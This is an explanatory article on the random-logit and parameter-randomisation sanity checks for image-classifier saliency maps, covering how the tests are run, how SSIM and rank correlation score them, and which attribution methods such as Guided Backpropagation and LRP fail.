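# Random-logit and parameter-randomisation sanity checks for saliency maps

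## What is a saliency map, and why does it need testing?

A saliency map scores how much each pixel in an image mattered to one output of a neural network. Shown as a heatmap over a photograph of a dog, it may highlight the dog's face and leave the lawn dark. Two tests check whether such a map depends on what it is supposed to explain. The random-logit test compares the map for the image's own class with the map for another class. The parameter-randomisation test replaces some or all of the network's learned weights with random numbers and compares the maps before and after. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed the second test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) ran both tests on a large group of popular methods in *When Explanations Lie*, and most of the methods failed.

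Sixt and colleagues mention one team that used saliency maps to locate evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans and another that used them to improve a classifier of whale sounds. Others hope to use them to debug networks or satisfy regulators. All of these uses assume that the map depends on the network.

### The classifier and its logits

An image classifier takes in pixel values and puts out one score per class. Between the two lie layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and passes the results through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In symbols, layer *l* computes

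h_l = [W_l h_(l−1)]⁺

where h_0 is the image, W_l holds the layer's weights and [ ]⁺ is the ReLU. Convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across the image, fit the same formula, since a convolution is also a matrix multiplication. Training adjusts the weights until the network sorts its labelled example images well, so whatever the network has learned sits in those weights. A network with random weights has the same layers in the same order and has learned nothing.

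The final layer produces a raw score, or logit, for each class. A network for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in this field, has 1,000 of them. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, but attribution work mostly leaves this step out. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave one reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, an early paper on saliency maps, while describing a related technique that generates a typical image of a class. The probability of a class can rise just because the scores of other classes fall, whereas its logit doesn't depend on those scores.

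An image has a separate saliency map for each of the network's logits, which makes 1,000 maps for an ImageNet network. Each map should show which pixels mattered for its logit. If a photograph contains a monkey and a spoon, the map for "monkey" should concentrate on the monkey and the map for "spoon" on the spoon.

### Four families of methods

An attribution method is a procedure that produces a saliency map from a network, an input and a chosen output. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, which differ a good deal in how they compute their scores.

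The oldest idea in common use is the gradient. In a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel affects the score. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the logit with respect to each pixel, which together form the gradient. Backpropagation, also used in training, computes them all in a single pass from the output back to the input. A gradient map shows how strongly the logit would respond to a small change in each pixel.

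A gradient measures only the effect of small changes to the input, so it can be zero even for an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, so x matters, but the function is flat beyond x = 1 and the gradient at x = 2 is zero. The paper's method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline (for photographs, a black image) to the actual input, then multiplies each pixel's total by the difference between its values in the input and the baseline. The scores sum to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline.

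Two related methods are simpler. Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value, which in a linear model gives that pixel's exact contribution to the score. SmoothGrad (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) reduces the speckle in raw gradient maps by adding random noise to copies of the image, computing a map for each copy and averaging the maps.

Grad-CAM uses the activations of the network's last convolutional layer, which form a stack of coarse grids, each showing where in the image some feature appeared. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the logit with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids together and keeps the positive part. The resulting map highlights a region of the image without fine detail.

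Black-box methods change only the input and leave the inside of the network alone. Occlusion, used in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), covers parts of the image and records how the output changes. LIME makes many altered copies of the image and fits a simple model to the network's outputs on them. SHAP approximates the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average effect of adding a feature across every order in which the features could be added. Each altered image needs its own run through the network, which adds computing time.

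### Passing relevance backwards

The fourth family, modified backpropagation, matters most for what follows. It still takes little compute, because it needs only a single pass from output to input, but it sends back its own score, called relevance, instead of the gradient. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) interpret positive relevance as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it.

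A neuron with two inputs shows what a backward rule does. Suppose the first input has the value 1 and the weight 3, and the second has the value 2 and the weight −0.5. They contribute 3 and −1, which sum to 2, and the ReLU leaves the 2 unchanged. If a relevance of 10 then arrives from the layer above, the backward rule determines how much of it each input gets. The basic rule of Bach and colleagues splits it in proportion to the contributions, so the first input gets 10 × 3/2 = 15 and the second gets 10 × (−1)/2 = −5, which still total 10. A rule that counts only positive contributions would give all 10 to the first input. The ordinary gradient would multiply the 10 by each weight, giving 30 and −5, without preserving the total.

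An input usually feeds several neurons, so its total is the sum of the shares it receives from each of them. The method starts at the logit being explained and repeats this step layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. It relies on the assumption that a sensible split at each neuron will produce a sensible map, but that assumption turns out to be unreliable.

The family is large, and its members differ in the rule they apply.

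| Method | What the backward rule does |
|---|---|
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) | Splits relevance by contribution; variants give positive and negative contributions different weight |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition | Splits relevance among positive contributions only, in layers that follow a ReLU |
| Excitation BP | Uses the same positive-only split |
| PatternNet | Estimates from data which direction in a layer's input carries signal rather than noise, and sends relevance along it |
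| PatternAttribution | Does the same after multiplying the signal direction by the weights |
| DeepLIFT | Compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, and shares out the difference |
| Deconvnet | Follows the gradient, but at each ReLU discards negative backward signals and ignores whether the ReLU was on |
| Guided Backpropagation | Discards the backward signal at a ReLU if the signal is negative or if the ReLU was off |
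| RectGrad | Lets a signal through a ReLU only where activation times signal exceeds a threshold |

One hybrid, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map to get the fine detail that Grad-CAM lacks.

### Why looking at a map cannot validate it

For years, researchers chose among the many saliency methods largely by eye. Smilkov and colleagues wrote that no ground truth existed for a quantitative evaluation, so they followed earlier work and inspected the maps visually. They considered a map coherent if its highlights fell on the object and not on the background. After looking at a random sample of 200 images, they judged their maps more coherent than those of two other methods.

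A network may well use the background of an image. If a map highlights the snow behind a husky, the method may be poor, or the network may have learned to recognise snow. We can't tell which from the map alone. Smilkov and colleagues likewise conceded that the speckle they were trying to remove from maps might be central to how the network decides. Sixt and colleagues think this ambiguity helps explain why bad methods survived so long, since it is easy to blame the network for an unreasonable map.

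More labelling cannot supply the missing ground truth for saliency maps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a map has as many unknowns as the image has pixels, while the network supplies a single prediction, so infinitely many sets of scores fit. "Importance" also has no agreed mathematical definition. Sundararajan and colleagues found problems with the obvious substitutes for ground truth. One is to draw a box around the object and measure how much of the map falls inside, but context, such as the leaf under a butterfly, sometimes contributes legitimately to the prediction. Another is to alter the highlighted pixels and check whether the prediction score drops, but it may drop only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data.

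Saliency methods also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two maps rank the features identically, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.) They add that asking which explanation is correct is usually the wrong question, because each method makes different assumptions about what importance means. Even if they are right, a practitioner still has several plausible heatmaps and can't choose among them by inspection.

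Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing method that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no network or training data. They did this for three photographs and an ImageNet network. Some of the saliency maps looked strikingly like the edge images, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. An edge image of a bird photograph highlights the bird, so a viewer who already knows that the network answered "bird" can take the outline as the reason for that answer. Adebayo and colleagues call this a risk of confirmation bias.

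Edges can enter a saliency map in more than one way. Any method that multiplies by the input can copy them directly from the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues had already warned that a black-and-white border may show up in the final map even if the underlying gradient map has none. The network's architecture can also produce them. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a tiny network with one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over the whole image. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which nearby ReLUs are on. In a uniform patch, neighbouring ReLUs are either all on or all off, so the map is flat. At an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes, and so does the map, even if the filter has learned nothing.

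In a medical example, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to predict a child's age in months from an X-ray of the bones, using images from a Radiological Society of North America challenge. They made a Guided Backpropagation map for one image, reset every weight in the network to a random value, and made the map again. The network could no longer predict age, but the two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a radiologist shown the second would have had no reason to distrust it.

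Sixt and colleagues later confirmed a bug in the 2018 code that kept Guided Backpropagation maps identical when the early layers changed. They report it for a different figure, a series of maps of a bird, and it is unclear whether the bug also affected the X-ray example. If it did, the match looks closer than it should. But the bug does not fully explain the problem, because in their own experiments the map still stayed the same after they randomised the network's last layer.

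Researchers still choose saliency maps by eye. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study of maps for detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports that applied papers in that area typically show only a few maps as illustration, so readers can't tell whether a map is informative or merely favours certain parts of the frame. Numerical scores can also mislead. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on recognising crop diseases, SmoothGrad pointed at the diseased spots on leaves more often than Grad-CAM did. But when the researchers randomised the network's final classifier layer, SmoothGrad's maps kept a mean rank correlation of 0.75 with the originals over 40 images, against 0.39 for Grad-CAM. They concluded that low-level image structure accounts for much of the SmoothGrad map, and that readers should therefore give less weight to its good localisation score.

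### The idea behind both tests

Even when nobody knows what the correct saliency map looks like, we can still know something about how it should behave. Every attribution method has what Adebayo and colleagues call invariances, which are changes to the network or the data that leave its map unchanged. Some are harmless, but finding one that is incompatible with a task is enough to reject the method for that task. To test a method, we make a change that should affect the map and check whether it does.

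The random-logit test compares the saliency maps for two logits, one of them chosen at random, while keeping the network and the image the same. The two logits share every layer except the last, where each has its own weights, and those weights make one a score for "cat" and the other a score for "dog". If the map is the same for both logits, it cannot show why the network scored one class higher than the other.

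The parameter-randomisation test replaces the network's weights with random values and keeps the image the same. This makes the logits meaningless, so a map that depended on what the network had learned should change substantially. If the map hardly changes, it can't help find out what went wrong in training. An edge detector would fail both this test and the random-logit test, because its output for a given photograph is the same for every class and every set of weights.

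## How are the two tests run?

Both tests compare two saliency maps of the same image, so each needs a way to make the second map and a way to measure how similar the two are.

### The random-logit test

1. Take a labelled image and compute the saliency map for its ground-truth logit, which is the logit of the class on the label.
2. Draw one of the other classes at random.
3. Compute the map for that class's logit, with the same network, image and attribution method.
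4. Score the similarity of the two maps.
5. Repeat for many images and average the scores.

"Ground truth" here means the label that came with the image, not a known correct saliency map. The network may predict a different class. If it classifies an image labelled "cat" as a fox, the test still starts from the "cat" logit.

Sixt and colleagues used 200 validation images, which were not used in training, and three kinds of network. The smallest has six layers and classifies the tiny pictures in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The other two, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, classify ImageNet photographs. VGG-16 is a plain stack of 16 weight layers. ResNet-50 is deeper and has shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it.

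The second class is drawn at random from 1,000, so it will usually be absent from the photograph, such as "teapot" for a picture of a cat. The test requires only that the map for "teapot" differ from the map for "cat". Sometimes the two classes are closely related. ImageNet includes more than a hundred dog breeds, and the maps for two of them may be similar even if the saliency method is working properly. Averaging over many images limits the effect of such pairs on the result.

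### The parameter-randomisation test

The most common version is cascading randomisation, which works down from the output.

1. Compute the map for an image and a chosen class from the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers.
3. Compute the map again for the same image and the same class.
4. Score its similarity to the original map.
5. Randomise the next layer down as well, keep the earlier ones random, and go back to step 3. Stop after the layer nearest the input.
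6. Average the scores over images at each stage.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write the score at each stage as

q_l = ρ(e, ê_l)

where e is the map from the trained network, ê_l is the map once randomisation has reached layer *l*, and ρ is a similarity measure. The comparison always goes back to the original map, never to the previous stage. The class also stays fixed, even though the damaged network would probably now pick another one. Plotted against the number of random layers, the scores form a curve, and an early drop means that the map depends strongly on the weights. To compare methods, Hedström and colleagues sometimes reduce the curve to the area beneath it.

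In independent randomisation, researchers randomise one layer, score the map, and restore the layer before moving on to the next. Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, prefer this version because it identifies the particular layers to which a method responds, whereas a cascade shows only how the method responds to a growing block of layers.

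A bottom-up cascade runs from the input to the output. Adebayo and colleagues included one in their appendix as "reverse cascading randomization". Complete randomisation replaces all the parameters at once, so there is only one comparison, as in their X-ray example. The resulting network is the same kind as the one at the last stage of either cascade.

The order of randomisation determines which faults the test can find. If a method's maps depended on the early layers but ignored the last one, a top-down cascade would expose the fault at the first step, because randomising the output layer would leave the map unchanged. Independent randomisation would expose it too. But a bottom-up cascade would change the map at the first step, and the later steps could hardly reveal that the last layer had no influence. Complete randomisation would miss the fault because it also randomises the early layers,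 which changes the map.

Hedström and colleagues recommend bottom-up or complete randomisation, because a top-down cascade leaves the early layers working and so may not change even a faithful map much. This is a good reason to be cautious about a moderate score from such a cascade. But this argument doesn't help with methods that ignore the last layer, which are the main concern of Sixt and colleagues, who randomised from the last layer to the first.

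### What the random numbers replace

Adebayo and colleagues re-initialised their networks by drawing new starting values, like those a network has before training. For a small convolutional network, they drew from a truncated normal distribution (a bell curve without its far ends) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01. They report that the results also held with a uniform distribution.

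Their ImageNet network, Inception v3, consists largely of blocks that each hold filters of several sizes. They randomised it block by block in 17 steps, each time replacing the filter weights, the biases (constants that a neuron adds to its weighted sum) and the batch-norm variables, which adjust the scale of a layer's activations. Training changes all of these, so replacing the filter weights alone would keep part of what the network had learned.

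*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes the parameter-randomisation test as a "random permutation of parameters". Taken literally, this means shuffling the weights a layer already has, which preserves their average and spread. Drawing new weights can change both, which can also change the size of the activations. Both procedures destroy the learned arrangement of the weights, but they may produce different scores.

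The 2018 paper also contains a data-randomisation test, which is easy to confuse with parameter randomisation. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. Because the labels were now unrelated to the images, the network could only memorise them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Both networks have trained weights, and the test checks whether a map depends on the real relation between images and labels. If a CT scan's map stayed the same when the network was trained on shuffled diagnoses, the map could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis. The online catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, includes a version that shuffles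 only some of the labels. Both versions require another round of training, whereas parameter randomisation needs only the trained network and a random number generator.

### How SSIM scores two maps

Both tests need a number for the similarity of two maps, and the usual choice is SSIM, the structural similarity index. It comes from research on image quality. A small window slides across both maps, and each position gives a pair of patches, A and B. Binder and colleagues give the score for one pair as

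SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C1) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C1) × (2σ_AB + C2) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C2)

Here μ_A and μ_B are the mean scores in the two patches, and the variances σ_A² and σ_B² measure the spread of scores around each mean. The covariance σ_AB is positive if the scores in the two patches tend to be high and low in the same places, zero if they have no linear relation, and negative if one patch's scores tend to be high where the other's are low.

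The first factor compares overall brightness and equals 1 when the means are equal. The second compares the patterns. C1 and C2 are small constants that keep the fractions stable when the other terms are close to zero. By convention, C1 = (0.01L)² and C2 = (0.03L)², where L is the width of the range of values a map can take, so on a scale from 0 to 1 they are 0.0001 and 0.0009. The score for the whole map is the average over all window positions.

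Take two patches on the [0,1] scale with equal means and a variance of 0.04 each. The first factor is 1, so only the second matters. If the covariance is 0.036, the patterns largely agree, and the score is

(2 × 0.036 + 0.0009) / (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.0009) = 0.0729 / 0.0809 ≈ 0.90

If the covariance is 0, the patterns have nothing in common as far as SSIM can tell, and the score is

0.0009 / 0.0809 ≈ 0.01

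Only C2 is left in the numerator. The score can also fall below zero. If B is an exact negative of A, bright where A is dark, and the means are still equal, the covariance is −0.04 and the score is about −0.98. A negative therefore scores as nearly the opposite of the original, although anyone looking at the two patches would recognise the same outlines.

In both tests, a low score is the desired result. SSIM is usually read the other way, with a high score meaning that a compressed or damaged picture still looks like the original. Treating a low score as good creates a problem because noise also scores low.

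### Rank correlation and histograms of gradients

Adebayo and colleagues also used measures other than SSIM, including Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels in each map by score and compares the two rankings. The correlation runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Multiplying every score in a map by the same positive factor doesn't change it, because the rankings stay the same. The correlation also doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged, so scrambling both maps in the same way would leave it unchanged. The same scrambling would generally change SSIM, which compares patches of neighbouring pixels.

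*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) reports the rank correlation twice, once for the signed scores and once for their absolute values. Suppose that randomising the weights flips the sign of each pixel's score with probability one half, without changing its size. The absolute rank correlation is then exactly 1, because the sizes are still in the same order. The signed correlation is about 0, because a pixel that counted strongly for the class is now equally likely to count strongly for or against it. Both figures are correct. Someone who sees only the absolute map would notice no change, but someone who uses the colours to tell positive from negative evidence would get a completely different account. The paper's results for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients were close to this.

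Another measure uses histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). "Gradient" here means change in brightness across the map, not the gradients computed by backpropagation. The procedure divides each map into cells, in this case 16 by 16 pixels, and records how much brightness change runs in each direction within each cell, so vertical and horizontal edges give different histograms. The score is the Pearson correlation between the histograms of the two maps. HOG is less sensitive than SSIM to small shifts, since an edge that moves slightly within its cell leaves the histogram much the same.

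Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM and HOG only for the ImageNet maps because they considered both measures suited to natural photographs. They wanted to avoid the somewhat artificial structure of their other images, which showed handwritten digits and clothing.

### What counts as a low score?

Adebayo and colleagues ran a calibration to find out what values these measures give for unrelated maps. They compared saliency maps for 50 ImageNet validation images with random noise, then compared pairs of noise images. The averages were as follows.

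| Pair | Rank correlation, signed | Rank correlation, absolute | HOG | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map and Gaussian noise | −0.0005 | 0.0003 | −0.0016 | 0.0003 |
| Integrated Gradients map and noise | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 0.0048 | 0.0002 |
| Gradient times input map and noise | 0.0008 | 0.0010 | −0.0024 | 0.0002 |
| Two uniform noise images | 0.0002 | −0.0015 | 0.078 | 0.0008 |
| Two Gaussian noise images | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | −0.0013 | 0.0002 |

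Apart from one HOG value of 0.078, every figure is close to zero. The SSIM values are lower than the 0.01 in the worked example, at least partly because the patch means differ here too, which reduces the first factor. Chance agreement of the kind found in noise therefore can't explain a score of 0.5 between two saliency maps.

Two maps of the same photograph will have a good deal in common if both follow its edges, even if they explain different things. The right similarity floor for an edge-following method is therefore above zero, but the calibration can't determine how far above, because it compares maps with random noise, which has no edges.

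The original test has no pass mark either, as Sriram and Conati point out. Adebayo and colleagues judged the maps by eye and by the shape of the curves. Sriram and Conati propose counting a method as sensitive to a layer if randomising that layer brings the SSIM below 0.99. They take this threshold from the 2004 study that introduced SSIM, in which people compared images of low and high resolution. Scores of 0.99 and above corresponded to "excellent" similarity, 0.95 to 0.99 to "good", 0.88 to 0.95 to "fair", 0.5 to 0.88 to "poor", and anything lower to "bad".

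This limit is lenient. The two patches that scored 0.90 in the worked example would count as different, although one pattern largely repeats the other. Sriram and Conati defend the limit by arguing that a sensitive method should show at least a minimal change, and they accept that some uses will need a stricter standard.

Their rule for a whole dataset is even weaker than their rule for a single image, which requires the score to fall below 0.99 for every layer. For a dataset, they subtract each score from 1, average the results over all layers and images, and require an average of at least 0.01. Suppose a method's map stays identical for nine layers of a ten-layer network, and its score drops to 0.5 for the tenth. The average is 0.05, five times what the rule requires, even though the method ignores nine of the ten layers. It is therefore better to report the scores layer by layer than to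 rely on a single average.

### Preprocessing can change the result

For a colour image, most attribution methods give each pixel three scores, one per channel, which the researcher has to combine before SSIM can compare the maps. For the gradient, Sixt and colleagues describe the usual practice, which is to sum the absolute values over the channels. One can also sum the signed values, but then positive and negative scores cancel. A pixel that scores 0.4 in red, −0.4 in green and 0 in blue gets a signed sum of 0 and is left blank, whereas its absolute sum of 0.8 may make it one of the brightest in the map.

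Taking absolute values of the finished map also discards information about which pixels counted as evidence for the class and which counted against it. Binder and colleagues cite work in which Integrated Gradients failed the cascade until the signs were kept. The signed comparison is the fairer test for a method such as this one, where the sign has a definite meaning. For a method that produces only positive scores, the choice makes no difference.

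The maps are then scaled. Adebayo and colleagues normalised theirs to between −1 and 1, and Sixt and colleagues scaled theirs to between 0 and 1 for the parameter-randomisation test. Min-max scaling uses the lowest and highest scores in a map, so every pixel's scaled value depends on those two extremes. Hedström and colleagues object that these extremes vary a lot and are almost arbitrary across methods.

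The SSIM formula shows how much this can matter. Go back to the two patches with a covariance of 0 and variances of 0.04, which scored 0.01. Suppose that each map also contains one extremely bright pixel somewhere else, and that scaling to [0,1] therefore squeezes our patches to a tenth of their former contrast. Each variance falls to 0.0004. The patterns are as unrelated as before, but the score is now

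0.0009 / (0.0004 + 0.0004 + 0.0009) ≈ 0.53

because C2 outweighs the variances. A sparse map with a few very bright pixels can thus look stable under SSIM merely because most of it is nearly flat.

With signed maps, min-max scaling to [0,1] can instead make unchanged regions look different. If the scores in the original map run from −1 to 3, a pixel with a score of zero ends up at 0.25. If randomisation changes the range to −3 to 1, the same pixel ends up at 0.75. A blank background with a score of zero in both maps then has an SSIM of only about 0.60.

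Binder and colleagues normalise differently, dividing the map by the square root of its second moment (the mean of the squared scores). Zero stays at zero, signs are preserved, and a single extreme pixel has less influence. Suppose a map has 10,000 pixels, of which 9,999 have a score of 1 and one has a score of 100. Dividing by the maximum reduces the ordinary pixels to 0.01. The mean of the squares is about 2, so dividing by its square root leaves them at about 0.71. However, the scaled map no longer has a fixed range, so someone still has to choose C1 and C2, which depend on that range.

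Sixt and colleagues also scored the inverted map and kept the higher of the two results, because randomising the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of the whole map with Deep Taylor Decomposition and one variant of LRP. Plain SSIM would give a flipped map a very low score, as with the exact negative above, and the method would appear to depend heavily on the last layer. The correction is sensible, since a flip of the whole map carries only one bit of information from the last layer and can't show a viewer which parts of the image mattered for which class. But keeping the higher score can only raise the result or leave it unchanged, so their figures may be higher than those from a plain comparison of the same maps.

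### Why scores from different papers don't compare

If one paper reports an SSIM of 0.6 and another reports 0.4, the difference is weak evidence of which method depends more on the weights, because the papers compute SSIM differently. Adebayo and colleagues scaled signed Inception v3 maps to the range −1 to 1 and used a window 5 pixels wide. Sixt and colleagues scaled VGG-16 and ResNet-50 maps to the range 0 to 1 and kept the higher of the scores with and without inversion. Binder and colleagues scaled maps by the second moment. The SSIM constant C2 is four times as large for the range −1 to 1 as for 0 to 1, because it grows with the square of the range's width. The steps of the cascade also differ, since one step may randomise a single layer in one network and a whole block of filters in another.

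No agreed protocol settles these choices. The DFKI catalogue allows for randomising the whole network, single layers, or a sequence of layers in either direction, and for scoring with SSIM, correlation or any other suitable measure. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), the review behind the catalogue, collected 362 publications on evaluating explanations and found that the field lacks standardised protocols. Comparing methods within one study is safer than comparing across studies, since the methods at least share a network, images and a way of scaling. But Binder and colleagues argue that even a ranking from a single study can mislead, because a noisier method has an advantage.

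### The tests in current libraries

Software packages now offer both tests, so researchers don't have to write their own code, but the packages also fix some of these choices. Xplique, a library from the DEEL project, implements the random-logit test much as described above. According to the library's documentation page, *Random Logit Metric*, the function computes the map for the true class, draws a different class at random, computes the map for that class and measures the SSIM between the two. It returns the mean over the dataset, and lower is better. Users must supply the labels in one-hot form, as a row of zeros with a single 1 at the position of the class. The random draw uses a fixed seed, 42 by default, so a second run with the same settings should draw the same classes, and users have to change the seed to see how much the result depends on the draw.

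Xplique's parameter-randomisation test differs more from the published protocols than its random-logit test does. According to DEEL's *Model Randomization Metric*, it uses Spearman rank correlation instead of SSIM, and by default it randomises only the top 25% of the layers, starting from the output. Users can choose another stopping point or start from the input. The test randomises a copy of the network, so the original weights don't change. The default is suited to finding methods that ignore the late layers, but it can't show whether a method ignores the early ones. Each run returns a score for only one stopping point, so producing the full curve takes repeated runs. A method's scores on Xplique's two tests aren't directly comparable, because the random-logit test uses SSIM.

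The parameter-randomisation test comes from a 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues, which also includes a test that randomises the training labels. The random-logit test comes from Sixt and colleagues in 2020, though DEEL's *API* overview credits both tests to Adebayo and colleagues. Other researchers had already noticed that some methods gave nearly the same map for every class, but they mostly went on to propose improvements to the methods.

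The PyPI (the public index of Python software) package description for Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations, correctly attributes the "Random Logit Test" to Sixt and colleagues and the parameter test to Adebayo and colleagues. It defines the random-logit test as the distance between the original explanation and the explanation for a random other class, and lists cascading and independent forms of the parameter test. Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* lists both tests under "Randomisation", separately from the faithfulness metrics. Hedström and colleagues have since added a smoothed and an entropy-based version of the parameter test.

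Quantus users still have to decide how to preprocess the maps. In another Quantus tutorial, the function that computes gradient maps sums the values over the colour channels and has separate options for taking absolute values and for normalising. Two people can therefore run the same test from the same library on the same network and get different scores if they set these options differently, so they need to report their settings.

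## Which attribution methods pass?

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM pass the parameter-randomisation test. Most modified backpropagation methods fail both that test and the random-logit test. The result for Integrated Gradients and related methods depends on whether the map keeps its plus and minus signs. Most of the evidence comes from the two founding studies of 2018 and 2020, and later work has mainly extended them to text and newer kinds of network.

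### The results of 2018

Adebayo and colleagues ran the parameter-randomisation test on three kinds of network. The largest was Inception v3, whose five highest-scoring classes include the right one for 93.9% of ImageNet test images. The other two were a small convolutional network and a small fully connected one, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. They trained these two on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. On MNIST the two networks reached 99.2% and 98.7% accuracy on new images, so their weights contained learned information that randomisation would destroy.

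The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomised, so both methods passed the study's test. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps showed no change in any network or on any dataset, however much of the network was randomised. The results were much the same when only one layer was randomised. Guided Grad-CAM failed even though it multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, presumably because the outlines a viewer notices come from the Guided Backpropagation map.

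Part of this result came from a bug in the 2018 code, which Sixt and colleagues confirmed. The bug froze the maps of both failing methods while the early layers changed, so the claim that the maps don't change at any stage is too strong. Guided Backpropagation still fails, because its map was also unaffected by a random last layer in Sixt and colleagues' own experiment. The evidence against Guided Grad-CAM is weaker, because they discuss no corrected result for it.

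The evidence for Grad-CAM's pass is also mixed. In the SSIM plot for Inception v3, its curve lies at the top, in a cluster with the two methods that failed, so Grad-CAM would have failed too if judged by SSIM alone. The paper notes the cluster in a caption but doesn't explain it. Grad-CAM's low resolution is probably part of the reason. It enlarges an 8-by-8 grid from the network's last convolutional layer to the size of the photograph, 299 pixels across, so each cell is about 37 pixels wide. Within SSIM's 5-pixel window, the map is nearly flat both before and after randomisation, which leaves SSIM little pattern to compare.

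The pass must therefore rest on the other measures and on the visible change in the maps. The crop-disease study *FedXCrop* adds some independent support, since its Grad-CAM maps changed much more than its SmoothGrad maps when the classifier layer was randomised.

The tests gave no clear result for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. Adebayo and colleagues tracked the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, through the 17 steps of the cascade. The bird's structure was still recognisable after several blocks of the network had been randomised. SSIM, the HOG score and the rank correlation of absolute scores all reflected this, but the rank correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

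By that last measure, the plain gradient has no advantage over gradient times input or Integrated Gradients, since the signed curves for all three coincide on Inception v3. The gradient did better only visually, because its maps also stopped looking like the originals.

The test with shuffled training labels divided the methods in a similar way. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed considerably when the network had memorised the shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation maps also changed visibly, but they still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit, and a viewer could easily have accepted them as explanations.

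### Two groups of methods

Guided Backpropagation was the only modified backpropagation method that the 2018 study reported as failing. Sixt and colleagues tested it along with Deep Taylor Decomposition, several variants of LRP, Excitation BP, PatternAttribution, Deconvnet, RectGrad and DeepLIFT. Where possible, they used existing implementations from the innvestigate and deeplift packages, and they added support for the shortcuts in ResNet-50. For RectGrad's threshold, they followed its inventors' advice and set the lowest 98% of the backward signal to zero.

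The two ImageNet networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, differ in ways that could affect a backward rule. ResNet-50 has shortcuts and batch normalisation, which VGG-16 lacks, and it ends in one fully connected layer rather than three. If a method had failed on just one network, that network's structure might have been the cause.

On the random-logit test, some methods produced almost the same map for the ground-truth logit and for a random other logit, with an SSIM very close to 1. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. There is no agreed pass mark, but any threshold between 0.8 and nearly 1 would divide the methods the same way.

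A score of 0.8 is not obviously low, though shared edges may account for part of it. Most of the range from 0.4 to 0.8 counts as "poor" similarity on Sriram and Conati's scale. The second group therefore passes in a limited sense. Its maps change with the choice of class, but the score doesn't measure whether they change in the right way.

An SSIM near 1 means that two maps are almost identical, as an example from Sixt and colleagues shows. They used LRP α1β0 to explain two logits of VGG-16 for the same image, "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel". In LRP, the parameters α and β weight positive and negative contributions, so this variant, with α = 1 and β = 0, counts only the positive ones. They scaled both maps to the range from 0 to 1, and the L1 norm of the difference between them, which measures the total absolute difference, was 0.000371. Even if this figure is an average over the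 pixels and not a sum, the maps differ on average by less than 0.04% of their range, too little for a viewer to tell them apart.

The standard datasets make it harder to notice when a saliency map doesn't depend on the class being explained. Sixt and colleagues point out that images in MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet contain only a single class of object. If a map for "cat" highlights the cat in a photograph, it looks right, and researchers have little reason to check whether the map for "spaniel" highlights the same pixels.

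On VGG-16, the parameter-randomisation test split the methods into the same two groups. Maps from one group kept an SSIM close to 1 even after randomisation had passed through all three fully connected layers and reached the convolutional layers, while maps from the other group changed. In one example, randomising the last layer changed the PatternAttribution map only by swapping its positive and negative scores across the whole image. The methods formed the same groups on ResNet-50 in both tests.

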